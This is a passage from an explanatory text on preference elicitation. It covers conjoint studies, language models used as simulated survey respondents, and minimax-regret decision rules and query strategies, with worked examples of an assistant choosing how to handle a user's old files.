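| Noisy answers, similar preferences | 0.604 | 0.597 | 0.630 | 0.595 |
| Accurate answers, varied preferences | 0.562 | 0.514 | 0.497 | 0.448 |
| Accurate answers, similar preferences | 0.450 | 0.404 | 0.441 | 0.392 |

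The probabilistic version removes the original method's weakness with noisy answers. Its prior helped by approximating the true distribution of preferences, which no real study knows. Aggregate customization also had an advantage, perfect pretest information.

The results with real respondents were more modest. Toubia and colleagues asked 2,255 wine enthusiasts in the United States, Australia and New Zealand about wines with different closures, origins and prices. The participants later ranked six cases of wine, and those outside Australia had a 1 in 200 chance of winning one. In Australia and New Zealand, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings averaged 0.483 with probabilistic polyhedral questions (without an informative prior) and 0.449 with aggregate customization. In the United States, the averages were 0.300 and 0.293. The overall difference narrowly missed the usual threshold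 for significance (*p* < 0.06). The estimation method mattered more, with hierarchical Bayes averaging 0.411 and the analytic center, which uses only the person's own answers, averaging 0.350.

### Language models as respondents

Recruiting people is slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to ask language models conjoint questions instead. If the models' answers matched people's, an assistant might also predict its user's answers without asking.

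Early results were mixed. In *Using LLMs for Market Research*, Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2025) ran the same conjoint studies on GPT-3.5 Turbo and on groups of about 300 people. For laptop storage and memory, the model's choices implied prices that were 64 to 90 percent of the human figures. For fluoride in toothpaste, people would pay $2.60 in one study and $2.90 in another, while the model's choices implied $8.20 and $9.30. The model's choices also wrongly suggested that shoppers would like pancake-flavored toothpaste. Fine-tuning the model on people's answers about ordinary toothpaste improved its match with people on the new flavors, but this approach didn't help with new product categories or with differences between groups of customers. Brand and colleagues described the model's estimates as "realistic and comparable" to human ones in the October 2025 version of the paper, but called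 them "often inaccurate and in some cases wrong-signed" in the April 2026 revision.

Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, tested five models on six published political science studies on topics such as immigration and housing. They gave each simulated respondent the demographic details of one real participant and, where the records allowed, the same profiles. Every model closely matched how often people chose each attribute level, but none met the researchers' threshold for matching individual choices in any study where they could test it. The models often got the direction of an attribute's effect right but its size wrong, and the typical error in an effect was frequently larger than 0.05, the median effect in well-known studies of this kind. Conjoint analysis is meant to measure trade-offs, but Hung and colleagues explain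 that a model can reproduce the average preference for skilled immigrants and still miss how people trade skill off against country of origin.

The published studies may have been in the models' training data, which would have made the task easier. But Hung and colleagues deliberately used inexpensive models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so the results don't show how well the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

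More information about each person has helped less than one might expect. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built "digital twins" by giving a language model a person's answers to more than 500 questions. Across 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, none of them a standard conjoint test, the twins' answers correlated with the real people's answers at only 0.20 on average. Models given only 14 demographic facts reached 0.145. *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Responses?* (2025) reports 77 percent accuracy for the best model in a survey about heating choices and judges this insufficient for practical use.

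Two studies are more favorable, though neither shows that a model can reproduce an individual's trade-offs. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reports a close match with people in 57 surveys about personal care products, but those surveys asked how likely people were to buy a product, not which of several they would choose. In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) used GPT-5.1 to create digital twins of 200 members of a Reddit forum on computer monitors from their posting histories. They tested the twins on 163 statements in which a member had preferred one level of an attribute to another, such as one panel type over another, and gave each twin only posts from before the statement. They report 87.73 percent accuracy, but also 149 correct answers, which would be 91.4 percent. Each twin then answered 16 conjoint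 questions, but Xuan and colleagues never asked the members those questions.

Mixing simulated answers with human ones doesn't cancel the errors in the simulated answers. Suppose 80 percent of a model's simulated shoppers buy a product, and each real shopper agrees with the simulated counterpart 90 percent of the time. The true share of buyers is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74 percent. A researcher who pools nine simulated answers for every human one gets 79.4 percent, and collecting more data in the same proportion won't correct the estimate.

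Wang and colleagues instead put the same questions to a small group of people and to the model, and learn how the human choice depends on the profiles and on the model's choice. They then use this relationship to convert a much larger set of simulated choices into predicted human choices, and estimate the part-worths from those. In a study of COVID-19 vaccine preferences, this reduced the human data they needed by 24.9 to 79.8 percent. In *Agentic Economic Modeling*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied a similar correction to a large survey of delivery options. With 10 percent of the human data, using the corrected choices gave more accurate part-worths than using that data alone, while using the model's raw choices gave slightly less accurate ones.

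### Accurate part-worths or a good decision

Conjoint studies usually aim for accurate part-worths because companies want to forecast demand for products they have not designed yet, and small differences can matter to them. In the wine study, the forecast share of the premium market for screw-capped wines with a $10 discount was 39.8 percent using probabilistic polyhedral questions and 44.3 percent using aggregate customization. Accurate part-worths are also valuable in public decisions where the options keep changing, and work on transplant policy uses similar cuts through a set of possible preferences.

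An assistant that has to make one choice for one person needs less information. Suppose the disk owner's weight on space is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.7, and the options are still leaving the files alone, compressing them or moving them to slow storage. Compressing, as before, is the best option throughout this interval. The question "Would you rather move the files or leave them alone?" is balanced, since it splits the interval at 0.5, but the answer would halve the uncertainty without affecting the decision.

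If the weight could instead be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, either compressing or moving could still be the best option. A question that split this interval at its midpoint, 0.7, might not determine which is better. Asking the owner to choose between the two options would split it at about 0.73 and determine the better one, provided the owner answered correctly. A decision-focused method looks for questions like this, for example by calculating how much each possible answer would reduce the max regret of the best available decision.

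## Minimax regret as a decision rule

The max regret of a decision is the most a person could lose from it, compared with the best available alternative, under any utility function the system still considers possible. A system following the minimax regret rule chooses the decision with the smallest max regret. The rule requires no prior and limits the person's loss.

### From pairwise comparisons to a decision

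Let $D$ be the set of available decisions, $U$ the feasible utility set, and $u(d)$ the expected utility of decision $d$ under utility function $u$. Braziunas and Boutilier build the definition in three stages. The first is the pairwise max regret of choosing $d$ instead of $d'$:

$$PMR(d,d',U)=\max_{u\in U}\,[\,u(d')-u(d)\,]$$

The max regret of $d$ is its pairwise max regret against the most damaging alternative, and the minimax regret is the smallest max regret that any decision achieves:

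$$MR(d,U)=\max_{d'\in D}PMR(d,d',U)\qquad MMR(U)=\min_{d\in D}MR(d,U)$$

Hyafil and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty*, first define the regret of $d$ under a single utility function, $R(d,u)=\max_{d'}u(d')-u(d)$, and then let an imaginary adversary choose the $u$ in $U$ that maximizes it. This gives the same number because the two maximizations can be done in either order.

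For the disk-space assistant, the best action has a utility of 10 if the owner doesn't need the files and 0 if the owner does. An action's regret in each case is the best action's utility minus its own.

| Action | Regret if the owner has no use for the files | Regret if the owner needs the files | Max regret | Worst utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete the old files | 0 | 20 | 20 | −20 |
| B: move them to slow storage | 3 | 2 | 3 | −2 |
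| C: only clear a cache | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

Minimax regret picks B. In pairwise terms, B can lose at most 3 to A and at most 2 to C.

The calculation also works when the feasible utility set is infinite. Suppose the owner's weight on disk space, $w$, lies between 0.5 and 0.9. Compressing the files has a utility of 0.7$w$ + 0.8(1 − $w$), moving them has $w$, and leaving them alone has 1 − $w$. The difference between any two of these is a straight line in $w$, so it is largest at one end of the interval. The maximum regret is 0.25 for moving the files (compared with compressing them, at $w$ = 0.5), 0.19 for compressing them (compared with moving them, at $w$ = 0.9), and 0.8 for leaving them alone (compared with moving them, at $w$ = 0.9). The assistant should therefore compress the files, which gives a minimax regret of 0.19.

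### What the bound guarantees

Regan and Boutilier state that, whatever the true reward function is, no other policy will outperform the chosen one by more than the chosen policy's max regret. Moving the files is therefore at most 3 worse than the best of the assistant's three actions. If the minimax regret is zero, the chosen decision is optimal under every utility function that remains.

All this holds only if the true utility function is in the feasible set. Suppose the owner runs a program that reads the folder every minute, so they lose 40 if the assistant moves the folder to slow storage and nothing if it clears the cache. An assistant that considers only the original two columns still computes a bound of 3 and moves the folder, and the owner loses 40.

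The bound is also relative to the available options. If they are all bad, a decision with no regret can leave the person badly off. The bound applies to expected utility, so a gamble that was the right choice beforehand can still turn out badly.

### Avoidable and unavoidable losses

Maximin picks C because its worst utility, 0, is higher than the other options' worst utilities of −2 and −20. This choice gives up 6 units of utility for an owner with no use for the files to save 2 for an owner who needs them.

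Maximin has a larger problem when some possibility is bad whatever the system does. Suppose the owner may also face a $50 penalty for exceeding a storage quota, which deleting the folder would reduce by $1. In this third column, A scores −49 and B and C score −50. Maximin now picks A, because −49 is the best of the three worst cases, and so risks files that may be worth $20 to the owner to save $1. The regrets in the new column are 0, 1 and 1, so the max regrets remain 20, 3 and 9, and an assistant using minimax regret still moves the files. Regret counts only the part of the penalty that a better action would have avoided, which is at most $1 here.

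Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, make the same case for infrastructure planning, where a single "disaster" scenario can determine the choice of plan even though the plans hardly differ in it. They also compared the two rules on random problems with three decisions and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost independently between 0 and 1. The average cost was 0.3429 when they minimized the worst cost and 0.3286 when they minimized the worst regret. The advantage is small, and results from random costs are weak evidence about real problems.

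The rules can also disagree when the system has only a lower and an upper bound for each option, as it often does during elicitation. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, works through the choice between two medical treatments. Suppose treatment A cures between 40 and 50 percent of patients and treatment B between 35 and 90 percent. Maximin compares the lower bounds and picks A. But choosing A could forgo 50 percentage points, while choosing B could forgo only 15, so minimax regret picks B. With two options and independent bounds, the rule amounts to picking the interval with the higher midpoint. (A planner who can split patients between the treatments can reduce the max regret further, and randomizing has a similar effect for a single decision.)

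Maximin can still be a reasonable choice for someone who would be ruined below a certain level of utility, since they may care more about that level than about missed opportunities. It is also easier to compute. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) reports that regret-based queries led to lower worst-case regret and maximin queries to higher worst-case utility, but the regret-based queries took more computation.

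### From statistics to unknown utilities

Leonard Savage proposed minimax regret in 1951, in a review of Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions. Wald had studied rules that guard against the worst case when no prior is available. Manski (2019) recounts in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that Savage called maximin "ultrapessimistic" and complained that it could make any amount of experimentation irrelevant. Manski confirms that in clinical trials the maximin choice does not depend on the data. In a trial with groups of equal size, minimax regret roughly amounts to choosing the treatment that did better.

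Savage defended the new rule mainly for groups whose members hold different opinions, as a compromise that keeps the largest sacrifice anyone makes as small as possible. By 1961 he regarded the minimax approach to statistics as a failure. Economists later revived the rule. According to Opocher's *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), theorists of policy choice have used the worst-case approach, usually applied to regret, more than any other since an influential 2004 paper by Manski.

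In this work, the unknown is a fact about the world, such as which treatment cures more people. Hyafil and Boutilier note that researchers applied the rule to imprecisely known utilities only much later. The formulas still work with utility functions in place of states of the world, but they bring two difficulties. One is as old as the rule, and the other becomes more serious when the system doesn't know the utilities.

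### An option nobody chooses can change the choice

Suppose the assistant finds a fourth option, D, a paid service that repairs and indexes old files. It wastes $30 for an owner who does not need the files and is worth a net $15 to an owner who does, so its utilities are −30 and 15.

| Action | Regret if the owner has no use for the files | Regret if the owner needs the files | Max regret without D | Max regret with D |
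|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete | 0 | 35 | 20 | 35 |
| B: move | 3 | 17 | 3 | 17 |
| C: clear a cache | 9 | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| D: pay for the service | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

Adding D changes the choice from B to C, even though D itself has the largest max regret. D raises the best attainable utility from 0 to 15 for an owner who needs the files, which adds 15 to the regret of every other action in that column. B's regret there is now 17 and C's is 15, and this small difference outweighs B's larger advantage in the other column.

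Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. He thought a reasonable rule should satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that an undesirable option should not affect the choice among the others. Maximin satisfies this condition in the example, since it picks C with or without D. So does a system with a prior, which prefers B to C whenever it puts the probability that the owner needs the files below 0.75, regardless of the other options. Minimax regret has no fixed order between B and C. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that no single preference ranking can represent the rule, and a theorist has to specify its choice separately for each set of options.

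Pairwise choices under minimax regret can even form a cycle. Suppose three possible utility functions give options X, Y and Z the values (2, 0, 1), (1, 2, 0) and (0, 1, 2). When only X and Y are available, the rule selects X, because X's maximum regret is 1 and Y's is 2. It also selects Y over Z and Z over X, with the same regrets of 1 and 2.

Anderson and Zachary are more worried about manipulation. They prove that if an option is the unique best under at least one scenario, someone can add another option designed to make the original one the minimax regret choice. In the original disk problem, deletion is the unique best action for an owner with no use for the files. If a storage company adds an offer worth 30 to that owner and −25 to an owner who needs the files, the maximum regrets of A, B and C become 20, 23 and 29, and that of the offer is 25. The assistant therefore chooses A and deletes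 the files without accepting the offer. Anderson and Zachary are thinking of firms bidding for public projects, and they point out that Britain's National Grid uses minimax regret to decide which parts of the network to reinforce.

Anderson and Zachary also show that, with three or more options, any rule that minimizes a continuous, non-decreasing function of the regrets and satisfies Chernoff's condition is equivalent to minimizing expected cost under some set of probabilities. A designer who wants to use regret without a prior therefore has to accept that the rule's choice will sometimes depend on which other options are on the menu.

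### Does menu dependence matter?

Opinion on minimax regret remains divided. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) finds the arguments for rejecting it convincing. It cites a result by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz that, under some technical conditions, four axioms lead to rules that depend only on the best and worst consequences of each option. Minimax regret violates one of these axioms. But such a rule, like maximin, can give weight to the unavoidable $50 penalty.

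In a 2019 paper, Manski replies that consistency across menus matters only if violating it makes someone worse off. A unique minimax regret choice is never dominated, meaning that no other option is at least as good under every utility function and better under some. Such an option would have no higher regret under any utility function, so the original choice could not be the only one with the smallest max regret. B in the first menu and C in the second are both undominated. Manski also cites Amartya Sen's argument that an axiom of this kind can't be judged apart from the context of the decision.

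Another reply draws on Savage's group interpretation, which treats the rule as a compromise among people who disagree. On this reading, a new option that some of them strongly favor can reasonably change the compromise, even if the group rejects that option. The two columns of the disk problem can similarly be read as two possible owners with claims on the assistant. Once D is available, clearing the cache or moving the files deprives one of them of a real opportunity.

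In 2011, the economist Jörg Stoye worked out which consistency conditions the rule does satisfy. Anderson and Zachary describe his eight axioms, which together imply minimax regret. Two of them are weaker versions of Chernoff's condition. One applies only when no option's outcome depends on the scenario. Under the other, adding an option that doesn't beat the best existing one in any scenario can't change the choice, unless the new option is itself chosen. D would be such an option if it were worth 0 instead of 15 to an owner who needs the files, and the assistant would still choose B. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that minimax regret therefore can't produce the decoy effect, in which people become more likely to buy a product when a clearly inferior version is offered next to it.

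Maximin gives up a different axiom, independence, which requires that mixing every option with the same gamble leave the choice unchanged. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) explains that expected utility satisfies this axiom in full, while maximin satisfies only a weaker version. Suppose the assistant picks A, B or C, and a coin toss then replaces its choice with D half the time. The expected utilities in the two columns become −10 and −2.5 for A, −11.5 and 6.5 for B, and −14.5 and 7.5 for C. Maximin switches from C to A, which deletes the files, even though the coin toss is the same for every option. Minimax regret stays with B because the coin toss halves every regret.

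These replies are persuasive when the menu lists what the system can actually do, but not when it includes an option that somebody planted or that only looks available. Designers therefore have to decide which alternatives count before they compute regret.

### A common scale

Finding the largest regret means comparing losses under different utility functions. This requires a common scale, which preferences alone do not provide.

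Regret does avoid one part of the problem. Adding a constant to a column changes every utility in it, including the best, by the same amount, so the regrets stay the same. But it can change which option maximin picks. If the analyst adds 30 to every number in the second column, the owner's preferences stay the same, but the worst utilities of A, B and C become 10, 7 and 1, and maximin picks A.

Multiplying a column does change its regrets. If the analyst multiplies the second column by $k$, the max regret is $20k$ for A, the larger of 3 and $2k$ for B, and 9 for C. B remains the choice for any $k$ between 0.15 and 4.5. Below that range the assistant deletes the files, and above it the assistant only clears the cache.

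A natural remedy is to normalize every utility function to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best. The result then depends on which outcomes the analyst includes. With only the three actions, the ranges before normalizing are 9 and 20, the max regrets afterward are 1, 0.33 and 1, and the assistant still chooses B. But suppose the scale also covers wiping the whole disk, worth −10 to the owner with no use for the files and −200 to the owner who needs them. The ranges are then 20 and 200, and the max regrets of A, B and C are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.45. The assistant now chooses A, deleting the files. Giving both possible owners the same range shrinks the losses of the one with more at stake.

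The rental-car scale, with the best car at 1 and the worst at 0, makes regrets comparable by assuming that the gap between the two cars matters equally under every utility function in the set. That may be reasonable for one person choosing a car, but it is harder to defend when the system doesn't know how much is at stake.

Expressing utilities in money avoids the need to choose a range. Opocher similarly interprets regret in policy decisions as compensation: if the policymaker had to compensate people for every wrong decision, the worst-case regret would be the largest possible payment. Opocher admits that this payment may not correspond to any real quantity, and a dollar may also matter more to one owner than to another. Using a prior does not remove the need to choose a scale, because multiplying the second column by 10 has the same effect on an expected-utility choice as multiplying the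 odds that the owner needs the files by 10. Where no scale is clearly right, the analyst can at least check how far the scale could change before the decision changes, as with the range from 0.15 to 4.5.

### Planning ahead or recomputing

A system that expects more information can use minimax regret to choose a plan beforehand that specifies what to do after each possible observation, or it can recompute the regrets each time it learns something. Lim and Park (2026) show in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that these two approaches may conflict.

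Lim and Park use the example of an experiment in Saudi Arabia that told some men how many other men supported women working outside the home. The researchers then recorded whether each man signed his wife up for a job-matching service. In one subgroup, 7 of the 30 men who received the information signed up (23 percent), compared with 1 of the 16 who did not receive it (6 percent). A minimax regret plan chosen before the experiment would still withhold the information from this subgroup. The plan in effect compares successes minus failures, which gives −16 for the informed men and −14 for the others, so the information scores lower because more men received it. Lim and Park doubt that a reasonable decision maker would follow the plan after seeing these results. Minimizing maximum regret over the effects that are still plausible given the data leads to providing the information.

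Elicitation systems normally recompute their recommendation after each answer, so they don't have to carry out a plan that the answers have made unattractive. If the answers are correct and the menu of decisions stays the same, an answer can only remove utility functions from the feasible set, so a decision's max regret can't rise. It falls only if the answer rules out the utility functions that produce the worst case for that decision.

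## Choosing questions that reduce worst-case regret

An analyst can work out the max regret of three actions by hand, but a car-rental system has to find the smallest max regret among 62 billion configurations, repeat the calculation after every answer, and pick the next question while the customer waits. Boutilier and colleagues use the regret calculation to choose questions as well. To find a decision's max regret, the system identifies the rival decision and the utility function that together produce the largest loss. It can then use them to decide which unknown numbers are worth asking about.

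### Computing the decision

As an optimization problem, minimax regret means choosing a decision $d$ and a number $M$ so that $M$ is as small as possible while

$$M\ \ge\ u(d')-u(d)\quad\text{for every } d'\in D \text{ and every } u\in U$$

Each pair of a rival $d'$ and a utility function $u$ adds a constraint, and there are far too many pairs to write down. Boutilier and colleagues use constraint generation, a standard technique in operations research that adds constraints only as it needs them:

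1. Solve a master problem: find the decision with the smallest max regret against a short list of rivals, each paired with a utility function. Because the list is incomplete, the result may be too low but never too high, so it is a lower bound on the minimax regret.
2. Solve a subproblem: find the true max regret of that decision, allowing any available rival and any feasible utility function. This is an upper bound, since the system could always stop and take the decision.
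3. If the two numbers are equal, stop. Otherwise, add the rival and utility function from step 2 to the list and return to step 1.

Suppose again that the disk owner's weight on space, $w$, lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The assistant can leave the files alone, compress them or move them to slow storage. The list starts empty, so the first proposal is arbitrary.

| Round | Proposed decision | Regret against the list | True max regret | Worst case, added to the list |
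|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leave alone | 0 | 0.80 | Moving, at $w$ = 0.9 |
| 2 | Move | 0 | 0.25 | Compressing, at $w$ = 0.5 |
| 3 | Compress | 0.19 | 0.19 | None needed |

Moving the files looks perfect in round 2 only because the only case on the list is the one where moving is best. By round 3 the bounds meet, so the assistant has found the minimax regret decision.

The method saves no work with only three options, but it saves much more in large problems. With hand-picked bounds on the customer's utilities, the car-rental problem needed only 63 of its 62 billion possible constraints and took 15 seconds on a 2006 computer. A house-buying problem with 48 million configurations needed seven constraints and took half a second. Boutilier and colleagues credit the structure of the utility functions, which are sums over small groups of attributes. When each number in the model has its own lower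 and upper bound, the program can compute the regret between two cars group by group. It subtracts the chosen car's lower bound from the rival's upper bound where the cars differ, and counts zero regret where they are the same, however uncertain the numbers are.

Answers to comparison questions, such as "I prefer this car to that one," complicate the subproblem because they link many of the numbers, so the program can no longer set each one to its bound independently. It has to search for the worst utility function and the rival at the same time. Boutilier and colleagues show how to write this search as a mixed integer program, a linear optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, and commercial software can solve it.

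The system can also stop before the bounds meet. In one car-rental run, the program generated the first ten constraints in 1.7 seconds and the first thirty in 8.9 seconds, and finished after 24.6 seconds with 57 constraints. The lower bound rose fastest at the beginning. A system that stops early can still offer a guarantee if it computes the true max regret of its latest proposal. It can also reuse its constraints for the next question, since a single answer usually changes the problem only slightly.

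### Halving the largest gap or questioning the current solution

If the minimax regret is still too high, the system has to ask a question. Boutilier and colleagues mainly study bound queries, which ask whether one number in the utility model is above some value. They always set that value at the midpoint of the number's current interval, so either answer halves the interval. The system then only has to choose which number to ask about.

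The "halve largest gap" strategy asks about the number with the widest interval. It comes with a guarantee. Let $n$ be the count of unknown numbers, and let $m$ be the total of the widest gaps in each group of attributes. The minimax regret cannot exceed $m$, and $n$ questions are enough to halve $m$. The minimax regret is therefore at most $\varepsilon$ after

$$n\log_2(m/\varepsilon)$$

questions. With 150 unknown numbers, reducing this bound from 16 to 1 could take 600 questions. In the worst case nothing faster is possible. That case arises, for example, when utility is a plain sum over attributes, every gap is equally wide and every combination of attributes is available.

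Most real problems are easier, because many of the unknown numbers don't affect the decision. The "current solution" strategy considers only the numbers that contribute to the utility of the recommended decision or of the alternative that causes its max regret, and asks about the one with the widest interval. In an example with made-up numbers, the assistant has bounds on the utility of three ways to deal with a folder.

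| Option | Lower bound | Upper bound | Max regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compress | 65 | 80 | 25 |
| Move to slow storage | 50 | 90 | 30 |
| Upload to a shared drive | 0 | 45 | 90 |

Compressing has the smallest max regret, and moving is the option that could beat it by the most. Uploading has the widest interval, so under "halve largest gap" the system asks whether uploading is worth at least 22.5. Neither answer helps, since uploading is certainly worse than compressing.

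Under the current solution strategy, the assistant ignores uploading and asks whether moving is worth at least 70. A "no" lowers moving's upper bound to 70, which cuts the max regret of compressing from 25 to 5. A "yes" raises moving's lower bound to 70. The max regret of compressing stays at 25, but that of moving is now 10, so the assistant switches to moving. However, Boutilier and colleagues note that an answer that raises the rival's lower bound, or lowers the recommended option's upper bound, may leave the minimax regret unchanged.

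The same idea suggests asking the person whether they would rather have the recommended option or its worst rival. If they prefer the recommendation, the answer eliminates the utility function behind the worst case. If they prefer the rival, that utility function remains possible, but the answer usually still shrinks the feasible set considerably. Either answer is always consistent with what the person has said before, so the system never faces a contradiction, but it also can't use one to detect a mistaken answer.

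### How many questions it takes

Boutilier and colleagues tested the strategies on 45 simulated users per problem. They drew each user's utilities at random within the initial bounds, and the users always answered correctly. In the car-rental problem, minimax regret started at about 18 percent of the value of the best car. The current solution strategy reduced it to under 2 percent after 80 questions and to almost zero after 160. The paper lists 150 unknown numbers in the model when reporting these results, but 435 when first describing the problem. In the house-buying problem, regret fell from 40 percent to under 5 percent in about 120 questions.

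"Halve largest gap" did much worse on the cars because it used questions on combinations of features that no available car has. A variant limited to available configurations did better, but not as well as the current solution strategy. Boutilier and colleagues conclude that the polyhedral methods of conjoint analysis, which also shrink the feasible set without considering which options are available, would be inadequate on their own for problems like these.

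They also compared the strategies with one that needs much more computation, because it calculates the regret that would remain after each possible answer to every possible question. It was practical only on small random problems, where the current solution strategy did almost as well. On the cars, the current solution strategy needed an average of 83 seconds per question. Limiting the calculation to five seconds made the recommendations approximate but hardly changed the quality of the questions. A faster strategy, which asks about the option with the highest upper bound and the option with the highest lower bound, took a tenth of a second and performed nearly as well as the current solution strategy. It solves the minimax problem only to check when to stop.

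Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge that 160 questions may be too many for an ordinary purchase, but consider it reasonable when the stakes are high. Their experiments use simulated users, who never get tired or misread a question. The results therefore show how much information a good decision takes, and real people may find it hard to supply that information. In *Efficient Exact Computation of Setwise Minimax Regret for Interactive Preference Elicitation*, Toffano, Viappiani and Wilson (2021) cite a 2010 test of the recommendation system UTPREF with real users as a sign that the approach works in practice.

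### Easier questions about parts of an outcome

Each question in the 2006 experiments covered one group of attributes, on the assumption that the numbers in different groups were on the same scale. This assumption is safe if the numbers are amounts of money the customer would pay. Otherwise the system has to measure the scale of each group, as generalized additive utilities require. Braziunas and Boutilier extended regret-based questioning to do this.

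Their system combines the local questions described earlier with global questions about complete cars. The global questions set the scales but are harder to answer. Each kind of question can be either a comparison of two outcomes or a bound query, which compares one outcome with a gamble.

To choose among local bound queries, the system gives each unknown number a score:

$$\text{score}=\text{scale of the group}\times|C|\times\frac{\text{gap}}{2}$$

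Here $C$ is how many more times the unknown number counts toward the rival's utility than toward the recommended car's, and the group's scale takes its value in the current worst case. A number that contributes equally to both cars has $C=0$, so the system never asks about it. In a group with a scale of 0.4, a number with $C=1$ and a gap of 0.5 scores 0.1, which is the most a midpoint question about it could reduce the regret between the two cars.

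Braziunas and Boutilier tested six strategies on 20 simulated users in the car-rental problem and in a database of 186 apartments. In the car-rental problem, five of the six strategies reduced the minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions. The sixth, which used only local comparisons, worked very well for about the first ten questions and then lost its effect. Strategies limited to local questions never reduced regret to zero, because they left the scales of the groups uncertain. A system can therefore begin with local questions, which are easier, and save the global ones for people who need a very strict guarantee. Updating the recommendation took about a second.

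### Learning a reward function

In a Markov decision process, the system chooses a policy, and the same unknown reward can count many times. Regan and Boutilier keep track of this with visitation frequencies. The frequency $f(s,a)$ is the total discounted probability that the system is in state $s$ and takes action $a$, added up over all time steps. With a discount factor of 0.95, a policy that took the same action in the same state forever would give that pair a frequency of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. The expected value of the policy is then a weighted sum:

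$$r\cdot f=\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,f(s,a)$$

Not every list of frequencies is possible. The total frequency of each state has to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted frequency of arriving from other states. Any list that meets this condition corresponds to a policy, which takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $f(s,a)/\sum_{a'}f(s,a')$. Choosing a policy is therefore the same as choosing frequencies, and its max regret over the set $R$ of feasible reward functions is

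$$MR(f,R)=\max_{r\in R}\ \max_{g}\ (r\cdot g-r\cdot f)$$

where $g$ contains the frequencies of the rival policy.

Regan and Boutilier minimize worst-case regret in a Markov decision process using constraint generation, with a single reward function for the whole process. The master problem produces a policy, and the subproblem finds the reward function and rival policy that maximize that policy's regret. They could not work backward one step at a time, as planners usually do, because an adversary who acted separately at each step could give the same state and action a different reward every time.

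The system then asks a bound query about one reward, again at the midpoint of its interval. "Halve largest gap" works as before. The current solution strategy multiplies each gap by the pair's frequency under the recommended policy or the rival policy, whichever is larger, and asks about the pair with the highest product. A gap of 0.2 in a reward with a frequency of 10 scores 2. A gap of 1 in a reward with a frequency of 0.05 scores only 0.05. Even a large error in that second reward would barely change the value of either policy.

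Regan and Boutilier tested four procedures, combining each of these two ways of asking with two ways of choosing a policy, minimax regret and maximin. They first compared them on 20 random problems with ten states and five actions, so each problem had 50 unknown rewards. Minimax regret with the current solution strategy reduced max regret to zero, which proves the policy optimal, in under 100 questions on average, or fewer than two per reward. The reward intervals still had 67.8 percent of their original total length. Minimax regret with "halve largest gap" shrank them to 15.6 percent but reduced regret more slowly. Across the 20 problems, the current solution strategy used no questions on most of the 1,000 state-action pairs and up to eight on a few of them.

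In simulation, the procedure found a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions, and the remaining questions served to confirm it. This can be measured in a simulation by comparing each policy with the best one for the true reward, which a real system can't do.

After the first few questions, minimax regret with the current solution strategy produced better policies than either maximin procedure, even when measured by worst-case value, which maximin is designed to maximize. Regan and Boutilier attribute this to the minimax-regret questions, which removed more of the uncertainty that affected the choice of policy.

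The larger test was the two-server problem, with 900 pairs of state and action. The servers answer the questions, and each answer takes heavy optimization and simulation, so asking fewer questions saves computation rather than human effort. Minimax regret with the current solution strategy brought the max regret almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12 percent of the pairs. With maximin, the same strategy's questions covered 68 percent.

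Bound queries don't prevent people from confusing a state's immediate reward with its long-run value. Regan and Boutilier leave this problem open, but they suggest asking people to compare whole sequences of states and actions. They also suggest comparing summaries that count the important events in each sequence, since long sequences contain a lot of irrelevant detail.

### The price of an exact answer

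Almost all the computing time goes into the subproblem. The master problem is an ordinary linear program, but the subproblem needs a binary variable for each state-action pair to describe the rival policy. Solving it exactly was practical only for small processes.

Regan and Boutilier therefore tried a linear relaxation, which lets those variables take any value between 0 and 1. The resulting rival policy may not make sense, but its reward function is still feasible. The program computes the best policy for this reward function and adds the pair to the list. In random problems, the error in the minimax regret averaged well under 10 percent, and the error in the max regret of a given policy did not grow with the number of states.

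The relaxation weakens the guarantee because it may miss the worst reward function. The regret it computes can therefore be too low, and a system that relies on it could stop asking questions too soon. The server experiment used the relaxation, which took under three seconds per calculation, so its near-zero max regret was an estimate. The loss under the true reward also fell almost to zero in that experiment. A designer who needs a firm bound could use the relaxation to choose questions, then solve the exact subproblem once for the final policy.

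Regan and Boutilier proposed two ways to handle larger processes. One is to compute in advance which policies are best in each region of the space of reward functions. The other is to use the structure of processes whose states break down into separate variables, much as the car-rental model uses groups of attributes.

### Choosing which options to show

Shopping sites and other recommenders often show several options at once. The person may accept one, or may just say which is best and keep looking. Viappiani and Boutilier (2020), in *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, prove that under minimax regret, the options that make the best shortlist also make the most informative question.

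They first extend max regret to a set of options $S$. The person chooses their favorite from the set, so the loss is the difference between the best option overall and the best option in the set:

$$SMR(S,U)=\max_{u\in U}\Bigl[\max_{d'\in D}u(d')-\max_{d\in S}u(d)\Bigr]$$

This is the setwise max regret, and the best shortlist of a given size minimizes it. Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate it with five items with two features each. The utility of an item is $w$ times its first feature plus $1-w$ times its second, and $w$ could be anything from 0 to 1.

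| Item | First feature | Second feature | Max regret alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.75 |
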